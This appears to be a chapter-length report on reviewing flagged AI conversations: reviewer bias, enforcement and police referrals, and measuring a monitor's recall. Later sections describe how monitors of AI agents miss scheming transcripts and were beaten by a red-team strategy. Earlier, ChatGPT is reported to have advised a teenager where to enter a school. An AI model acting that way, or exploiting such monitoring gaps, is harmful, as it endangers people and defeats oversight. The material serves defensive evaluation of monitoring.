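Conversations are slightly harder to judge than single messages. *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, measured agreement among crowd workers using a version of kappa for several raters. On chemistry, it reports that agreement fell from 0.70 for single exchanges to 0.66 for conversations, which it attributes to disagreement about when the risk begins.

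Even expert reviewers may disagree about a case. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate, because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores would not have resolved that disagreement.

The remedy for a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. If a reviewer mistakenly judged the prompt instead of the answer, better training should help. If two reviewers read a rule differently, the rule's owner should rewrite it. If they disagree about what the rule should protect, someone with authority over the policy has to choose, and reviewers can then use that choice as a precedent.

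### Deference to the machine's label

A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may repeat it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When other workers saw the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. The workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

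The task was interpretive and the workers were not trained in it, so professional reviewers may defer less. Even so, the experiment undermines the common use of agreement among reviewers as a quality check. All five workers backed a suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted it. Reviewers who saw the same verdict may therefore agree only because they copied it.

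Deference is also a problem when the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People given the model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The suggestions did not make people significantly less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but people missed most of those questions with or without them.

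In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people shown a model's judgement did worse than unaided people on the examples the model had got wrong, but people shown only the evidence the model had found did not. A review screen could therefore show the cited messages first, ask for a provisional view, and only then reveal the summary's harm level. This reverses part of Anthropic's order and takes longer, so an operator might reserve it for severe cases and a random share of the others.

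Reviewers' decisions also depend on how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the right figure let more errors through but made fewer needless corrections. In a review tool, confirming a flag and rejecting it should take the same number of steps.

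Participants caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying the written definitions. If misuse reviewers are similar, they will catch a summary that misquotes the user more often than one that misapplies the policy. Showing the relevant rule beside the case may help. People sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who admired it, and a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect.

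### Tired reviewers and disturbing material

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computers for attacks, also have to review many false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or two to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation.

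Reviewers of AI traffic can end up in much the same position. At five minutes a case, a reviewer gets through 96 cases in an eight-hour day. In the earlier staffing example, fewer than one of those would be truly harmful with the first monitor alone, compared with about 25 after the second monitor. Better filtering therefore saves labour and gives reviewers regular practice in recognising misuse.

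*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) treats fatigue as measurable, and its indicators include the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. An operator can track this share by day and shift, as well as how often a second reader reverses a decision. If reversals increase towards the end of a shift, shorter shifts will help more than reminders to concentrate.

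According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, social-media moderators sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift and often have 10 to 30 seconds for each. That is too little time to read carefully, let alone to read a random sample of an account's messages.

The material can also hurt the people who read it. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that moderators who view streams of traumatic content have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Much of this evidence concerns images and videos, whereas reviewers of chat logs mostly read text. But *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes similar concerns about AI red-teamers, who have to repeatedly draw disturbing content out of a model and document it.

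Summaries can reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material, since a reviewer can often recognise a violent or sexual case from a plain description and open only as much of the original as the decision requires. The operator can also rotate reviewers between categories and hide images until a reviewer chooses to open them.

### What language models can take over

A language model can merge near-copies, draft the summary, find the relevant messages and compare them with each rule. It can also close clear cases. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok uses models this way to label short videos. The system accepts a model's label when the model is very confident either way and sends the rest to a person. If the person disagrees with the model, a second person decides.

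Chen and colleagues report that this cut human labelling by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion, with no loss of quality compared with people alone. Quality staff check samples of the accepted labels at the same rate as human ones. The labels are used to train other models and measure how common each problem is, and do not by themselves cause a video to be removed.

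The way the operator presents the rules greatly affects how many violations a model catches. One model caught 22% of sexually suggestive videos when it received the whole guideline at once. It caught 48% when it judged 17 narrower rules separately, and 65% with examples of past decisions. The share of its flags that were correct fell from 97% to 89% over the same steps.

Investigating an account is harder than labelling a video because the model must decide what to look up. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,247 security alerts from a recorded four-day attack. GPT-4.1 could search the surrounding records before it closed an alert or passed it to an analyst. The researchers compared five ways of organising its work, and with each one it missed at least 40% of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack.

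The model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one common method, it dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned a record. A reviewing model could make the same mistake with the chemistry student by finding no earlier flags and closing the case, even though the account was only three weeks old.

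Asking the model to check its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The model also gathered no more evidence before closing an alert than before passing it on, even though nobody might ever look at a closed alert again.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but the researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts. The attack alerts in this sample were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two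 detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2%. Requiring more evidence before closing an alert is sound, but the 3.1% needs confirmation on other data.

People's errors and models' errors call for different checks. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's mistakes were fairly random when they worked unaided but followed a pattern when they had been given machine suggestions. A second person can often catch a colleague's mistake, but Chen and colleagues found that a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first. A model that misinterprets locksmiths' slang will make the same error with every locksmith, but once someone notices, one change to the model's instructions may correct all of these errors.

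Such patterns can also affect some users more than others. TikTok's most capable labelling agent wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos in the language group where it performed worst, compared with 8.6% in general. An operator should therefore check automatically confirmed flags separately for each language.

### How decisions return to the monitor

Reviewers can use each closed case as a precedent and as a training example for the monitor. Closed cases can also change the model that answers users. Anthropic uses flagged outputs to update reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to adjust system prompts, the standing instructions a deployed model receives. The chemistry case should enter the training data only after the reviewer closes it, because "keep watching" doesn't classify it as harmful or harmless.

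Reviewers' decisions also lead to exceptions, such as a rule that stops flagging questions about laboratory safety. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how such exceptions build up in a public collection of security detection rules. Over nine years, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87% were still in force three years after they were added.

Attackers can exploit exclusions that are easy to satisfy. Any program whose author picked the right filename, with no special access to the computer, would satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name. A misuse monitor would have the same weakness if it ignored every message that mentions a course. A safer exception depends on something the user can't just type, such as a verified agreement with a university. It should also have an expiry date and a stated reason, because people won't dare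 remove an exception they don't understand.

A more basic flaw is that labels from the queue cover only messages the monitor flagged. In the first section's example, the monitor caught 80 of 100 harmful messages. If reviewers label only flagged messages, the monitor's recall appears to be 100% instead of 80%. Misuse is also far more common among the labeled messages than in the overall traffic, so the operator has to recalibrate any monitor trained on them.

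Retraining the monitor on the cases it flagged can then widen the gaps in what it catches. Suppose that 50 of the 100 harmful messages are openly worded and 50 are disguised, and that the monitor catches 48 of the open ones and 32 of the disguised ones. Disguised messages are then half of the misuse but only 40% of the harmful training examples. The next monitor may recognise them even less well, which would make them rarer still in the following round of training. Labelling a random sample of unflagged messages can correct this, although a sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in five chance of containing a harmful one.

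Reviewers also distort the labels when they defer to the monitor. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from unaided people, it averaged 0.47 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The same answers averaged 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. An operator who wants to know whether a monitor is improving should have reviewers label some cases without seeing its score, and keep those cases out of its training data.

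## Deciding what to do after review

The reviewer closed the chemistry student's file. A reviewer who instead concludes that a user probably means harm has to choose a response. If it is too mild, a dangerous person keeps a working account, but a harmless person can lose their work or get a visit from the police if the response is too harsh.

### Eight possible responses

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if the user is harmless | Risk if the user is harmful |
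|---|---|---|---|
| Close the case | An innocent explanation that fits the whole record | None | The misuse continues |
| Keep watching | A specific doubt that the next messages could settle | Staff read more of their conversations | The harm happens before the next review |
| Steer the answers | Warning signs, on a subject where details could be misused | Vaguer answers, often with no explanation | They find the details elsewhere |
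| Warn | A clear breach by someone who might stop | Embarrassment and lost trust | They learn that someone noticed |
| Restrict a feature | Misuse that depends on one capability | They lose part of the service | They switch to another tool |
| Suspend | A serious or repeated breach | Hours or days of lost work | They return when the suspension ends |
| Ban | Confirmed serious misuse, or breaches after a warning | They lose the account, its history and perhaps income | They open a new account that nobody is watching |
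| Refer to the police | Signs of a real threat to someone, with enough detail for police to act | A police visit, disclosure of private conversations, possibly arrest | Police may lack grounds to act |

The table lists responses from mildest to most severe, but an operator does not have to try them in that order. For example, a user who seems to be planning an attack for tonight should not get a warning first. Some responses also interfere with others. After a warning or a ban, the operator can no longer monitor the user without the user knowing.

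The model for setting thresholds also applies to choosing a response. A harsher response is worthwhile when the extra harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the user is harmful, exceeds the extra burden on a harmless user, multiplied by the probability that the user is harmless. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Share of harm prevented | Best above this probability if the harm is 10,000 | Best above this probability if the harm is 1,000,000 |
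|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 5 | 20% | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| Suspend | 30 | 35% | 1.6% | 0.017% |
| Ban | 500 | 60% | 16% | 0.19% |
| Ban and refer to the police | 20,000 | 80% | 91% | 8.9% |

A reviewer should be about 91% sure before calling the police over the smaller harm, but 9% is enough for the larger one, even though nine out of ten people referred at that level would be harmless. The threshold also depends on how bad a mistaken police visit is. If the harm of a mistaken visit is valued at 200,000 instead of 20,000, the threshold for the larger harm rises from 8.9% to about 50%.

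### Steering answers and restricting features

A service can steer a model's answers by adding instructions to the system prompt for one conversation or one account. Anthropic does this automatically when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. The user still gets a reply, but the model leaves out the parts that would help with misuse.

OpenAI announced a version of this for violence on 30 October 2026. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously if the information could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* adds that this can apply even to questions that look harmless. OpenAI said it would start rolling out the safeguards within a few weeks.

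Suppose a user wrote last week about hurting a former partner and now asks how long a security company takes to respond to an alarm. A steered model could discuss home security in general and omit response times. If the earlier message was dialogue for a novel, the writer gets a less useful answer and may never learn why. This harm is small, so the operator needs much less evidence to steer the model than to suspend the user. But users can't appeal steering they don't know about, so the operator should set a date on which it ends unless new signs of misuse appear.

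Steering is also easier to detect than logging. A suspicious user can ask the same question from a new account and compare the answers.

In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, part of its work on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but such a feature should affect everyday chats least, and the result doesn't show how novelists or people describing past abuse would rate their answers. The work covered self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

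Restricting a feature makes sense when the misuse depends on one capability. An operator that suspects an account of running a click farm could turn off its computer use and leave ordinary chat available. If the user was actually testing a website, they lose one tool for a few days instead of the whole account.

Some restrictions require no evidence about the individual. OpenAI is limiting practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers "even when there's no sign of violent intent", according to the October post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A sixteen-year-old who asked the burglar-alarm question would therefore get a restricted answer whatever the reason for asking. Because OpenAI estimates age from behaviour and other signals, it will sometimes restrict adults too. They can confirm their age through a verification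 company (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), but they have to hand over more personal data to do so.

### Warnings and suspensions

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a more formal sequence of warnings and suspensions for people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT stops the conversation, shows a warning and, if the user is signed in, hides the chat from their history. In some cases OpenAI then suspends the account and emails the user to explain why, how long the suspension will last and what they can do, according to Business Today. Repeated violations can bring longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure.

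Reports differ on how long the suspension lasts. The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) and Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* both put it at 24 hours. Business Today, which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that the company has not specified a standard period.

Users can appeal a suspension, but OpenAI doesn't restore access while it considers the appeal. A one-day suspension will often end before OpenAI decides. The appeal can still matter, because an uncorrected violation might count towards a longer suspension or a ban. An operator should therefore keep deciding appeals after access returns, and remove the violation from the account's record if the user was right.

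The process covers personal accounts on the web and mobile apps. It does not currently cover business, education or healthcare workspaces, voice mode, the desktop apps or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An operator that leaves out parts of its service needs another way to handle the same requests there, or users can easily avoid the warning.

The warning explains the harm such material causes and points to services that help people stop. OpenAI developed it with child-protection organisations and an academic researcher. Warning users makes sense where some might stop if confronted, and a request for this material is a clear enough breach to justify telling them. It would be a poor response to someone carefully and slowly working their way into a company's network, because they would learn that their requests had been noticed.

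OpenAI's October measures apply a similar sequence to violence. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. Several flags on one account are weak evidence if they all come from the same mistake. A crime writer working on one book could have five chats ended in a week, so a person should check that the flags are right before OpenAI pauses the account.

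### Bans and appeals

Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged activity in context, then dismiss it, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. When they find a bannable offence, the company aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal.

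Anthropic granted 1,700 of 52,000 appeals in late 2025, or 3.3%. The share of all its bans that were mistaken may differ from this rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people it bans.

The success rate of appeals can be well above or below the share of bans that were mistaken. Suppose a service bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them by mistake. Half of those 50 users appeal, as do 20% of the 950 who broke the rules, for a total of 215 appeals. If reviewers reverse 20 of the mistaken bans and uphold every correct ban, the success rate is 9.3%, although only 5% of the bans were mistaken. Thirty harmless users remain banned. If every rule-breaker appealed, the same 20 reversals would give a success rate of about 2%.

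To estimate its real error rate, an operator has to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. The second reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion, for the same reason that reviewers should sometimes judge a case before seeing the monitor's label. Appeals also work better if users know which rule they were banned under. The operator can name the rule and the approximate date of the messages without revealing the score or the phrase that triggered the flag.

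A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to monitor. The operator stops receiving messages from the banned account, and if the person opens a new one, it starts without the old account's flags unless the service can link the two.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had to decide whether the owner had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for referral required.

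The shooting in February 2026 killed eight people. After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had not caught this person. OpenAI shared the second account with the police.

OpenAI itself reported these facts. The company had an interest in making its decision look reasonable, but admitting the ban, the missing referral and the second account went against that interest.

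Other details come from unnamed sources who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by the Indian newspaper Mint. They said the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees took this as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. O'Leary confirms in the letter that reviewers considered a referral but doesn't mention any disagreement.

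Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence and aiding and abetting the shooting. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states also sued the company, The Indian Express reports. They allege more broadly that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others and helped some of them plan violence. The plaintiffs in all these cases still have to prove their claims.

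Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly in a letter to the community for not alerting the police.

OpenAI had started changing its referral rules several months before O'Leary wrote. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning violators and periodic checks of its automated systems' violence thresholds.

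The monitor worked in this case, and a person read what it had flagged, but the case went no further because a referral required imminent planning. Someone who will act in eight months may not have an imminent plan to describe, so this requirement will miss people at an early stage. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. Police might have found nothing they could act on, or they might have intervened and changed what followed.

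The second account was a separate failure. After banning someone for violence, an operator should search for the person's other accounts and keep searching for a fixed period. In the most serious cases, it could also consider leaving the account open and steering the answers, but only while a specialist is reading new messages quickly enough to act on them.

### The argument inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, according to the *Journal*'s sources, staff from OpenAI's investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to discuss roughly ten cases and decide when the company should contact the police. The investigations team wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 that OpenAI typically made each year. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, and Altman had reportedly expressed the same view internally.

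Two of the reported cases involved teenagers. OpenAI told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates in sessions lasting hours. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT reportedly continued the role-play and advised him where to enter the building. The employees who described the case did not know of any violence he had committed since.

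One argument for more referrals is that a missed attack can kill many people, whereas most mistaken referrals do damage that is easier to repair. The police can also check things that a company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour. OpenAI now makes a similar point in its October post, crediting police, families and mental-health professionals with "critical authority, context and real-world reach" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

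OpenAI argued for restraint, saying that too many referrals could also do harm, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. This objection is stronger because attacks are rare. If one in 200 referred users would otherwise have attacked someone, police would visit 199 others for each potential attacker. Some users might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and the operator would lose the warning sign and the chance to direct them to help.

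Both arguments are sound, and a rule based only on how violent the text is would serve neither side well. The Texas case involved a real gun and a real school map, which most violent fiction lacks. Such details raise the probability of an attack much more than another page of graphic role-play, and they give the police something to check. On the reported facts, the case for referral was stronger than OpenAI's leaders judged, even though no attack is known to have followed.

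Besides the police, an operator can tell a teenager's parents. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, and Constantin report that since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. This is less intrusive than a police visit, and a parent may know whether there is a gun in the house. It works only for linked accounts, and only if the alert arrives. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

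OpenAI also weighs privacy differently when the danger, such as suicide, is to the user. In 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions" (TechNadu, *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). Its April 2026 policy reserves police referrals for risks to others and directs people in crisis to helplines, professionals and people they trust.

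### From a few dozen referrals to more than 200 a quarter

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, compared with the earlier figure of 15 to 30. The earlier figure came from unnamed sources rather than from OpenAI, so the two may not measure the same thing.

Even if they do, the increase could have several causes. OpenAI loosened its criteria and worked on its detection systems, and the number of conversations may have grown. After Tumbler Ridge, the company also had a strong reason to refer doubtful cases that it would once have closed, so the increase could reflect greater caution, better judgement or both.

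OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries received them, how many concerned specific people or how many led to charges. The total number of referrals is not enough to judge the results. For example, if 20 referrals a year once included 10 real threats and 800 now include 40, the company would be catching four times as many threats, but the share of correct referrals would have fallen from 50% to 5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many threats the company still misses and what happened to the other 760 people.

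The company supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a Brazilian farmer. Rijo reports that the man was accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

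If those dates are right, his detention began around 20 June, so the referral cannot be one of the 200 made from July onwards. The referral may have prevented a murder or been a serious mistake, and the arrest alone doesn't show which. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. An operator should send both, because without the replies investigators can't tell whether the user proposed a plan or was answering a question from the model, or whether the conversation began as fiction.

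OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates. A useful report would give how many cases reviewers considered for referral, how many they referred to the police, and what the police found in each referred case.

### Which reports the law requires

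US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it. They don't have to search for it, but a provider that monitors traffic will find some and have to report it. The provider must then preserve the reported material for a year, so if it deletes its logs after 30 days, it needs an exception for this material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, while OpenAI's violence referrals came to roughly two a day in the third quarter.

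No general federal law requires an AI company to report a user who seems likely to hurt someone. The Stored Communications Act, to the extent it covers chatbots, permits a provider to disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. This standard resembles OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk. An operator that wants to report users to the authorities earlier should therefore get legal advice on whether it may hand over their messages without a court order.

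The European Union goes further in Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely but not imminent. The law is unsettled on how far private chatbot conversations count as hosted content, but an operator with European users should decide its position before a reviewer finds a case that might need reporting.

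After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would take certain steps, but it did not say the law required them. The families' negligence claims may test whether a company can still be liable for staying silent. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that therapists can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, but a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess the danger. An AI company may have only an account and several days of messages, although it has them because it chose to monitor and review them.

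## Measuring what the log catches and misses

Reviewers can warn, ban or report only the people whose conversations reach them. To find out how many misusers they miss, an operator has to measure recall, which it can't do from the review queue alone. Precision is much easier to measure because it depends only on the flagged conversations. In the staffing example, the monitor flagged 10,089 of a day's million conversations, and reviewers who read them all would find 90 harmful ones, a precision of 0.9%. Recall is those 90 divided by all the harmful conversations that day, but that total is unknown because nobody has labelled the 990,000 or so that the monitor didn't flag.

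Even precision depends on reviewers being right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that look for flaws in the environments where the company trains its models, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Suppose reviewers of user traffic made the same mistake with a fifth of the harmful cases that the second monitor passes on. They would confirm 58 of 272 flags instead of 72, and measured precision would be 21% instead of 26%. The operator might then raise the threshold even though the monitor was working. Having a second person reread a random sample of dismissed flags would reveal the reviewers' mistakes.

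### Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. At five minutes each, this takes 833 hours.

If a share q of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that all 10,000 in the sample are harmless is (1 − q)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on q. In general, n harmless draws give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

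Three in 10,000 of 990,000 conversations is 297, so the monitor may have missed anywhere from none to 297 harmful conversations. Since the log held 90, recall could be anywhere from 23% (90/387) to nearly 100%.

In the staffing example, the monitor actually missed 10 harmful conversations, so its recall was 90%. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one of them. But even if the monitor had missed 100, for a recall of 47%, the sample would still include none of them about 36% of the time. If reviewers found one harmful conversation in the sample, they would estimate that the monitor had missed 99 in the full traffic, and their estimate of recall would be 48% instead of the 100% they would get from a clean sample.

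To show that recall is at least 80%, the operator would have to read about 132,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones, which would take about 11,000 hours. Even a monitor with 90% recall would pass this test only about a quarter of the time, because a sample that large would probably include at least one harmful conversation that the monitor missed.

Spreading the work over a year makes it manageable, at about 362 conversations a day for four reviewers. But the result is then an average over a year in which the operator has probably changed the monitor several times.

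The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only 80%, the upper bound on missed conversations rises from 297 to 371. The calculation covers only misuse that a reviewer can recognise from one conversation. A reviewer who read a single night of the click farm's activity might well label it harmless, so estimating recall for that kind of misuse requires reviewing a random sample of accounts with their histories.

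### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most of the monitor's misses may score just below the log threshold. The operator can therefore divide the unflagged traffic by score and read a larger share of the higher-scoring part, rather than spend nearly all the reading time on conversations about recipes and travel plans. In the invented example below, reviewers again read 10,000 conversations.

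| Unflagged conversations | Total | Read | Each one read stands for | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses | Upper bound on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the log threshold | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 25 |
| All lower scores | 970,000 | 5,000 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 582 |

The operator must weight each discovery by the number of conversations it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection. The two harmful conversations near the threshold each count as four, for an estimate of eight misses. Treating the 10,000 as a simple random sample would give 198.

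The estimate of recall is now 90/98, or 92%, which is close to the truth. But the worst case is worse than before because reviewers read only half as many low-scoring conversations. The upper bound there is 582 misses, so recall could be as low as about 13%. If reviewers found one harmful conversation among the low scores, it would count as 194 and cut the estimate from 92% to 31%.

Sampling near the threshold therefore gives a poor lower bound on recall, but it works well for deciding whether to move the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include the whole upper band would add 20,000 flags and about eight harmful conversations. At five minutes a flag, reviewers would spend more than 200 hours for each additional harmful conversation, compared with about nine hours for each one already in the log.

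It also can't find misuse that the monitor scores as clearly harmless, as ModernBERT did with many unfamiliar web attacks. To find that misuse, the operator needs to choose the sample by something other than the monitor's score, such as a different model's score or whether the account opened this week. The weights remain valid as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

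### Planting cases with known answers

An operator can plant harmful conversations in the traffic and count how many reach a reviewer, instead of searching for rare misses. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic reported a small test of this kind on its offline monitoring of its staff's AI agents. In that system, language models flag suspicious activity, then a second stage filters out common false positives and summarises the most worrying cases for researchers. Anthropic added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them.

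A result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. If an operator planted 200 cases and 160 reached a reviewer, the range would narrow to roughly 74% to 85%. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, so that the test also measures how long they take to open a harmful case and how often they dismiss it.

The harder problem is choosing what to plant. Anthropic's update also gives results for one of its first-stage monitors on several sets of cases.

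| Test cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| The five red-teaming transcripts | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts showing recklessness or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
| A hard benchmark of 20 cases | 87% |
| The same benchmark with 200,000 tokens of harmless activity before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy found by METR's tester | About 0% |

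The padded benchmark is harder than Anthropic's real traffic in one respect, because the monitor normally runs many times during a long transcript. Even so, the same monitor's recall ranges from perfect to almost zero depending on who chose the cases. An average over these rows would have no clear meaning, so an operator should report each kind of case separately and include some based on misuse that was discovered without the monitor.

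The last row comes from a red-teaming exercise, in which the tester adapts to the monitor instead of planting fixed cases. A successful attack proves that a way past the monitor exists, and the time the tester needed gives a rough idea of how hard it is to find, but neither shows how many users have found it. The strategy that almost always beat Anthropic's monitor might never occur in real traffic, or it might account for most of the serious misses.

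### Measuring at the end of the pipeline

The table shows results for the first stage only, and a flag does no good if a later filter removes it. Anthropic's second stage removed 95% of the first stage's flags. The first stage flagged two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it focuses on high-risk scenarios.

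The company's August figures show the same trade-off. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true positives. If a first stage catches 90% of harmful cases and a second keeps 45% of those, reviewers see about 40% of harmful cases. An operator who published the 90% figure would be reporting more than twice the share that the whole system catches.

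Anthropic acknowledged in April that it regularly updated the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. A filter that removes a class of false positives can easily remove some real cases too, and precision will still appear to improve. An operator can guard against this by running the planted cases through each updated filter before deploying it. Some of the cases should stay hidden from the people who write the filters, or they will gradually tune the filters to the test.

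### Rescanning with a newer model

An operator that has kept the conversations can estimate the log's recall by having a better model reread them. Suppose a newer model rereads the day's million conversations, and reviewers confirm that 50 of those it flags are harmful. If the original log contained 45 of those 50, its estimated recall is 45/50, or 90%. Since the log held 90 harmful conversations in all, the estimated number of harmful conversations that day is 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by checking how many animals in a second catch carry marks from the first.

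The method works only if the two models' errors are independent. If both models missed another 50 harmful conversations because they were disguised, the estimate would still be 90%, but the true recall would be 60%. Because language models tend to make the same mistakes, the operator should treat the result as an upper estimate. Fraud complaints or payment records are a better second source, since they don't depend on how a message reads.

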